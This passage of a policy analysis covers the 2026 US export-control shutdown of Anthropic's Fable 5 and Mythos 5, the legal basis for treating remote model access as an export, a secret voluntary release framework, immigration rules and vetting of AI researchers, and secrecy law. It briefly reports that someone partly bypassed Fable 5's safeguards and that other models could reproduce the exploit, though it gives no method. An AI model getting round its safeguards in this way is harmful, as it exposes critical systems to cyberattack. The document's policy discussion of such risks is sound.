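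Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the bypass unlocked only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one exploit. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the claim is specific enough for others to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions.

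Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. The letter, as Reuters describes it, neither supports nor rules out that suspicion.

#### The partial release and the end of the controls

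Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier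 in areas relevant to national security, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and compute for joint testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

In his July testimony, Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the directive and that none had to. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but is-informed letters need not. This procedure makes sense for a letter that stops one shipment to a suspicious buyer, but here it allowed a single department to shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

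Members of Congress asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He would not confirm it, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, carries out such evaluations. According to Anthropic, the center later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is right, the center's opinion of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown, unless officials had a concern they did not disclose.

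### Whether using a model is an export

Someone who uses a closed model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds problems with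 applying either power to Fable 5.

The firm first asks what the controlled item was. Earlier rules had treated weights or source code as items, but never a model itself. For a model to count as "technology", it would have to be information necessary to develop, produce or use some other controlled item, and the letter did not name one.

It was also unclear what counted as the export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove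 doubt about a power an agency already has.

The directive's breadth is the hardest part to defend. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians using the model for ordinary office work. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

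The government's best reply is that Congress wrote the power over emerging technologies broadly because it could not predict which technologies would matter. If a model can do the work of an expert hacker, a foreign agency can get much of the model's value by using it remotely, without having the weights. This is a good argument for giving BIS power over remote access, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of the existing rules, because BIS had said for years that remote access was not an export under them.

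A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left the courts little time to consider the government's legal theory, and the government could try it again with another company.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out compulsory controls on new models. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to set up a voluntary system within 60 days. It has these steps:

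1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
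5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The order says that this section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the tests are classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether the framework applies to its model.

The White House says it completed the framework on August 1, but it has not published it. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

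#### The argument that this is licensing

In October, the legal publication Lawfare published the best-known statement of this argument, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may read the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published two months earlier by the Center for American Progress, had set out the reasoning. The government now sets the standards that a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early, and influences when the public can use it. No single step amounts to licensing, but what happened to Anthropic gives companies a reason not to ignore the process.

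OpenAI's experience supports this view. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

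Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, came close to confirming the argument. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Saying this in public greatly changes how a voluntary process works.

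Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, but critics at other think tanks agree. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary regime.

The framework still differs legally from a licensing law, under which a company commits an offence if it releases a model without permission. Under the framework, the release is lawful unless the government sends a letter, which the company can challenge in court. But the difference may be small for a business, because a short wait before a release costs much less than a sudden withdrawal afterwards. The letter to Anthropic arrived three days after the release, when customers had already started using the product.

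The framework is worse for companies than a formal licence in one respect. Licensing laws normally include published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, but the framework gives companies none they can rely on. The public also cannot tell whether the government treats competitors equally. Conner warns that a president could use early access to reward allies, such as a political party before an election. This abuse is hypothetical, but secrecy would make it hard to detect.

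Under the framework, officials can influence when a company releases a model but do not decide when it trains one, so this is not a state-led sprint. A review of up to 30 days does not have to slow research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. If the tests are good, the review could catch dangers that a company in a hurry would miss.

### The security case and the costs

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A foreign military could use such a model to break into power grids, banks or weapons systems. Fable 5 gave the public the same underlying model, with safeguards that someone had just partly bypassed. Officials could not know at once whether the bypass was an isolated fault or the first of many. They could reverse a shutdown within weeks, but they could not undo the damage if they waited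 and were wrong.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It mainly objects to the standard the directive implied. No developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so a rule that withdraws a model after one narrow bypass would stop nearly all frontier model releases. The company also expects that someone will eventually bypass its safeguards broadly. That risk remained when the government let Fable 5 return on July 1, so officials must have either accepted it or decided that Anthropic's new promises made up for it.

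How much the shutdown achieved depends mainly on what foreign militaries could get elsewhere. If Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article from the think tank project Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain for this reason. The security case for controls is stronger when they cover abilities that only the newest closed models have. Even then, given the present gap between American and Chinese models, a control would delay China by a few months. The delay would be useful if American companies and agencies spent it fixing their software, but the shutdown also took the best tool for this away from the organisations using it.

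*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A closed model falls between the two, because its developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once the weights are published, export controls can work only at other chokepoints. Controls on access therefore fall most heavily on American companies that keep their weights private, which are also the companies best able to monitor misuse.

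Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks and face longer-lasting uncertainty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of everyone who uses an AI system. A bank with offices in London and New York might then have to give colleagues on the same team different tools. Foreign customers also have more reason to choose an open-weight Chinese model, because the US government cannot switch it off. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warns that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

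Developers also face a planning problem. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it and still received the letter. The Cato Institute (2026) wrote the next day that laboratories would have to keep watching for "creative" uses of old laws. Developers will probably consult officials earlier and more often, which is easier for a large company with a Washington office than for a start-up or a university laboratory.

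Researchers could be harmed most if BIS adopted the directive's reasoning as a general rule. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company might need a licence whenever a foreign employee develops or maintains its AI systems, even inside the United States. A professor could also need one when a foreign doctoral student uses a frontier model for an experiment. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The restriction covered any safety researchers among them who might have helped repair the safeguard that prompted the order.

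## Immigration rules and the vetting of AI researchers

A government that fears espionage may want permanent limits on foreign researchers, like the temporary ones that the June 2026 directive placed on Anthropic's staff. But fear of a rival also makes it want AGI quickly, which requires researchers who are scarce and often foreign. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A classified project would have the most trouble hiring, because security clearances normally go only to citizens.

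### Where leading AI researchers study and work

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times reprinted the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one person as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. The figure compares where people from each country now work, though both versions make it sound like a count of people who changed countries.

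The ratio comes from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. The study covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and defines a person's origin as the country of their first degree. It found 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every one of American origin working in China. The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who earned a doctorate in the United States and then went home, so it does not show how many return. It also does not show when the 30 arrived, and some may have lived in the United States for decades.

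The imbalance is partly because China educates far more of these researchers. If researchers from each country were equally likely to work in the other, the ratio would still be about four to one. The actual ratio is 30 to one, so a researcher educated in China is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated researcher is to work in China.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
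|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China, among those with a first degree from there | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

Some of the change since 2022 may come from a change in method. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) explains that the earlier edition used a much smaller random sample, while the new one traced about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors through career histories they had entered on the conference's submission website. The ratio is especially uncertain because, judging by the study's other figures, only about 50 American-educated authors in the 2025 sample worked in China. Conference papers also under-represent people at companies that keep their methods secret,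 which probably makes the American share look smaller than it is.

The available information about the companies also shows how much they depend on Chinese researchers. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post, cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Half of the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

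The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with a first degree from China who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. That rate is close to normal, since about 90% of Chinese doctoral students have historically stayed for the long term. But the few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind China's best open-weight model.

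A Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Fortune. This is compatible with the Carnegie study, in which the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points from 2022 to 2025. The number of researchers in a country reflects many years of arrivals, so it can stay high long after arrivals begin to fall. IANS similarly reports that the effects of recent visa limits may not be visible yet.

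China also depends less than it once did on American training. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers had never had an affiliation outside China, so keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped them.

### General immigration policy

Most of the new barriers come from a broad effort to restrict legal immigration and have little to do with AI or espionage. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for the H-1B, a temporary work visa for specialised jobs. Federal judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026) reported a second ruling against it around the start of October.

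The fee had a large effect while it applied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in Shen's *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acknowledges a drop of more than 90% in H-1B petitions that go through American consulates. These petitions are mostly for workers still abroad. The Chamber represents employers and opposes the fee, but it attributes the number to DHS.

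DHS then tried a different legal route. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes charging $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the annual quota. DHS justifies the charge as recovering the cost of running the immigration system. It expects 85,000 such petitions and about $8.8 billion in revenue a year, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Universities and certain nonprofit and government research organisations would not pay, because the quota does not cover them. The fee was still a proposal in late October.

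The largest AI companies could easily afford the new H-1B fee. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved H-1B status for 219 Anthropic workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Paying the new fee for every approval would have cost about $23 million, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. A start-up with five employees would find the fee much harder to pay. The fee would therefore do more to concentrate foreign researchers in the biggest companies than to keep them away from frontier models.

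Changes for students could matter more, because most foreign scientists enter the country as students. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Closing America's Front Door* that a graduate usually works for one to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), a programme attached to the student visa, and then looks for an employer to sponsor an H-1B or permanent residence. In October DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. A university would pay $100,000 for a science graduate who used all three years. The public could comment until November 9.

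O'Brien works for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, and thinks the fees would "essentially destroy" the programme. That seems likely if the rule takes effect unchanged. A university gains little from a graduate's first job, so it has no commercial reason to spend $70,000 on it, and O'Brien mentions no exemption for AI or any other field the government considers strategic. A government rushing to build AGI would be turning away doctoral graduates whom American universities had just trained.

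Other changes add uncertainty for foreign workers. The State Department reviews the social media accounts of H-1B applicants. DHS has proposed ending the 60-day period that foreign workers have to find a new job after losing one. This would make it riskier for a foreign researcher to resign over a safety concern. The administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many foreign workers need for permanent residence.

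#### Anthropic's warning to investors

In October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It listed this alongside selective investigations and licensing restrictions. Separately, it warned that general immigration policy could make recruitment harder.

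The filing is weak evidence that the government plans any such action. Companies list many risks that never happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if one does. But Anthropic had already lost government business after refusing to drop limits on military use of its models, so it had reason to take the risk seriously. Officials have wide discretion over individual visas and rarely have to explain a delay. They could therefore use ordinary immigration rules to pressure one AI developer, without needing a new law or saying that the dispute was about AI.

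### Restrictions made for security

A few restrictions do aim to keep knowledge from China. The oldest still in effect, a proclamation Trump signed in 2020, bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support the merging of civilian and military technology. Ma and Yang consider tighter visa rules, including the proclamation, and the growth of the Chinese AI industry likely reasons more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Ma called for the proclamation's repeal in the Washington Post.

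In March 2025, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access by nationals of adversarial countries to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the two senators were still urging the department to act on its own. They cited about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,300 long research assignments, 2,100 jobs, and more than 5,000 in-person or remote uses of laboratory facilities. These categories may overlap, and they do not show how many of the people worked on AI or saw anything sensitive.

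The national laboratories matter more to the AI competition than they used to because the Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission. In January, eleven senators asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at the laboratories, according to *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*. Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, so the senators argued that even an honest researcher could come under pressure that no background check would predict.

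Before the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, officials also discussed barring foreign employees at private American laboratories from using these models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Another directive that month required the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to offer security help, including staff vetting, to companies that wanted it.

| Measure | Main purpose | Latest known status |
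|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | General immigration policy | Voided by a judge in June 2026; second ruling against it by October |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | General immigration policy | Proposed in August 2026 |
| OPT fees for universities | General immigration policy | Proposed; comments closed on November 9, 2026 |
| 2020 limits on Chinese graduate students | Research security | In effect |
| GATE Act | Research security | Introduced in March 2025; not law as of June 2026 |
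| Licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | AI security | Imposed and lifted in June 2026 |
| Government help with vetting AI staff | AI security | Ordered in June 2026; voluntary for companies |

The general measures affect far more people than the security measures, and they are poor at screening out security risks. An employer would pay the same fee for a Canadian mathematician as for a Chinese chip designer, and the fee would be no obstacle to a spy whose employer could pay it.

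### What happened under the China Initiative

The best evidence on how security measures affect researchers comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department also charged academics, often with hiding Chinese funding or affiliations rather than spying. Prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against the dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists they had accused of fraud, according to the Marine Corps Times.

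Two surveys recorded widespread fear. In 2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at American research universities. Sheehan and Zhuang cite its main result, that 42% of the Chinese respondents felt racially profiled by the US government. About 9% of the other respondents felt the same, which suggests that the fear was not just general unhappiness with the government.

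*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more willing to respond, so the survey may overstate how common these fears were, and many of those who had thought about leaving may stay.

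The same paper counted departures using the addresses on scientific publications. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions in 2010 and more than 2,600 did in 2021, with a faster rise after 2018. But the increase began long before the China Initiative, Chinese universities were improving throughout the period, and the pandemic disrupted travel. The initiative probably added to the departures, but this count cannot show by how much.

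*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) better separates the effects of political tension from other causes. It uses CVs and publications to compare changes in the behaviour of ethnically Chinese scientists with changes among similar scientists over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2–6%. These results cover political tension in general, of which the China Initiative was only one part.

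*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations into researchers' foreign ties, which began in 2018. It compares American life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when measured by citations. Most of these scientists were never investigated themselves.

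None of these studies covers AI researchers alone, and Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 out of 100 suggests that AI lost fewer established people than other fields. High salaries and access to chips may have kept them. But the pattern is similar, because it seems much easier to deter people from coming than to drive out those who have settled. The damage is therefore easy to miss during a sprint, since laboratories would keep nearly all their senior staff for several years while the supply of future ones shrank.

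The studies also leave out the benefits. Fear of prosecution may have stopped some researchers from sharing secrets, but nobody can count thefts that did not happen.

### Exclusion by nationality or vetting by access

In their July 2026 Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel propose that AI companies vet people according to the harm they could do. They model this on the technology control plan, a written set of rules for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Chip and defence companies already use these plans to manage deemed exports.

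| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no need for controlled information | Check immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for cyber or weapons abilities | Also examine travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern |
| Copy model weights or switch off safeguards | Also use standards like those for security clearances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

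Companies would log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In most industries, recording who opened which file is enough, but an unreleased model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

Nationality would still play some part in the rules under the plan. Chinese nationals would need individual export licences to work with some controlled technology, and could not do that work while they waited. The government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data, so companies would probably have to keep Chinese nationals off some weapons-related tests.

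California law is another obstacle. If a company hires an outside investigator to check an employee, the employee can ask for a copy of the report, which could reveal what counterintelligence officers know. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources, but an employee who lost access because of a mistake would have no evidence to challenge.

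#### What each approach would miss

The Manhattan Project shows the weaknesses of both excluding researchers by nationality and vetting them. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Enrico Fermi, who was still a citizen of Italy, an enemy country, when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Vetting failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy at Los Alamos, who had passed British security checks.

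Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 250 of them Chinese nationals, and that three of the Chinese nationals and one American are passing secrets to China. Excluding all Chinese nationals would stop three of the four leakers and lose 247 honest researchers. Vetting everyone might catch two of the four and wrongly bar 4% of the honest researchers, or about 40 people. Exclusion would therefore stop one more leaker than vetting but lose about 207 more honest researchers.

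Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra person could steal. Losing a fifth of a laboratory's general research staff would probably slow its work more than one leak would help China. If only 20 people can copy the model's weights and five of them are Chinese nationals, strict rules for that group would lose the laboratory at most five people and could prevent the theft of the whole model. This supports Khawam and Schnabel's plan to concentrate the strictest checks on very few jobs. For the same reason, the senators' argument about pressure from Chinese intelligence is more persuasive for those jobs than for a whole national laboratory.

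Khawam and Schnabel's plan would also treat regular travel to China and continuing contact with people there as warning signs, but nearly every researcher with parents in China has both. Unless vetters look closely at each case, the plan could in effect exclude people by nationality. Khawam and Schnabel also overstate how many people the United States stands to lose. They cite a figure that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, but the newer Carnegie study found that 69% work in China.

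Automation could make the errors more common. Agencies have begun using AI to search academics' publications for foreign ties, and the Marine Corps Times reports that such tools confuse the timing and nature of research partnerships. David Cattler, who until September led the agency that vets people for security clearances, supports using AI tools to find patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent.

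Excluding a researcher can also help the rival directly. The Federation of American Scientists points out that when the government refuses someone a grant because of their affiliations, that person still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere. This applies even more strongly to AI staff, who would leave with years of experience of what works and what fails. Neither immigration rules nor vetting stops hackers, who can steal weights without an insider's help.

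### China's recruitment and travel limits

China faces the same conflict but has dealt with it differently. It competes openly for foreigners. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. Recruitment programmes such as Qiming also approach leading researchers who have no ties to China. Xi Jinping wants the country to have a competitive advantage in attracting talent by 2035.

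Few foreign AI researchers have moved to China so far. The Carnegie figures imply that about 95% of the leading AI researchers working in China took their first degree there. China has done much better at keeping its own graduates, who no longer have to move abroad and work in a second language to get a job at the frontier. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) said there was evidence that China's talent programmes had been effective. This is easier to believe of programmes that bring Chinese scientists home than of those that recruit foreigners.

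China also restricts travel by its own AI experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information then reported that DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These reports describe official advice and one company's practice, not a published law, so it is hard to know how many people the limits affect.

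Travel limits protect secrets that the researchers already know and make it harder for an American company to hire those researchers. The limits also cut them off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and could discourage Chinese scientists overseas from returning if they fear being unable to leave again. Foreign recruits have the same reason to hesitate, and neither the grants nor the new visa would reassure someone who expected to lose their passport after joining a leading laboratory.

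## Trade secrets, secrecy orders and the freedom to publish

A government can control where researchers work and still fail to keep an important idea secret if one of them publishes it. American law strongly protects publication. Officials who wanted to keep AI knowledge secret would have to rely on several older laws that Congress wrote mainly for weapons, patents and stolen business information.

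### What the existing laws cover

| Legal tool | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Compensation | Reach over AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret and economic-espionage law | Someone takes secret business information by improper means | The thief, and anyone who knowingly uses the information | The owner can sue for damages | Weights, code and methods that the owner keeps secret |
| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security | The applicant and anyone else who knows of the order | The applicant can claim for losses and for government use | Only inventions in patent applications |
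| Atomic Energy Act | Information concerns nuclear weapons or the production of their materials | In principle everyone, including whoever worked it out | Awards for some inventions that the act bars from patenting | Only nuclear information, which could include a model's answers |
| Classification | An official decides that disclosing government information would damage national security | Officials, contractors and others who accept a duty of secrecy | None, apart from what a contract provides | Government projects and contract work |
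| Rights in funded inventions | Someone makes an invention with federal money | The university or company that took the money | None for the government's own use | Patentable inventions, but usually not weights |

Trade-secret law fits AI best. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and unpublished training methods fit that description. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a thief can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 15 if the theft was for a foreign government. In early 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing the company's AI secrets. But a conviction cannot retrieve a copy that has reached another country, and the law does not let the government stop a company from publishing its own work.

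The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. It restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but it would be hard to keep narrow, because a method that brings AGI closer may also improve translation software, whereas nuclear weapon designs have few civilian uses.

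Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or commissioned. They cannot classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security. A company's independent research is therefore exempt, but a state-led sprint to build AGI could change that without a new law. If the government paid for a model or took over the project, it could classify the weights, the methods and the safety tests.

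The government's rights to inventions it funds do little to keep them secret. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university usually owns what it invents with a federal grant, and the government gets a free licence to use it. Model weights are generally treated as data, so the funding agreement matters more for them than patent law does.

### How a patent secrecy order works

Anyone who wants a patent has to describe the invention, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, which can require it to withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. According to the US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the agency must believe that disclosure "would" harm national security, or only that it "might" if the government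 has a property interest in the invention. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. Violating an order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

The Federation of American Scientists' table *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 45 in 2020. The Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them and the NSA two. The table does not give the subjects of the inventions, so the increase may be unrelated to AI. Few applicants fight an order. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to lift one and 20 to modify one or allow some disclosure, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

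FAS's *Invention Secrecy 2016* (2016) explains that most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support. Orders on purely private inventors are rarer and legally weaker, because the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to block speech in advance. There were 25 such orders in 2023 and none in 2024. In *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013), FAS said it knew of no inventor who had made the First Amendment argument in court.

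Inventors can seek compensation for a secrecy order, but it is hard to get because they have to prove they lost income from an invention that the order kept secret. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes Constant v. United States, in which a court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could justify a claim. After a trial, the inventor got nothing because the evidence was too speculative. If an inventor and an agency cannot agree, the agency may pay at most 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

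The act has a large gap for AI because developers can avoid it by not applying for patents. Leading developers already keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets. An academic can publish first and still has a year to apply for an American patent, but by then a secrecy order would achieve little. At Congress's direction, the Patent Office once considered extending the orders to protect "economic security", according to FAS's *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"*. That would have covered many more commercial inventions, but developers could still have avoided the orders by not applying for patents.

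### The exemption for published research

University researchers have a separate protection. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research is defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the work. Export rules similarly exempt research intended for publication, so a professor can discuss it with a Chinese doctoral student without a licence.

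The exemption depends on the freedom to publish. If a university signs a contract that lets a sponsor block publication for security reasons, the work may no longer qualify, and export licensing can then apply inside the laboratory. A government in a hurry could narrow the exemption without repealing it by adding approval clauses to grants or federal compute agreements. The Genesis Mission would be an obvious place to start because it includes many university-led projects. This concern dates back to at least 1982, when a report recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

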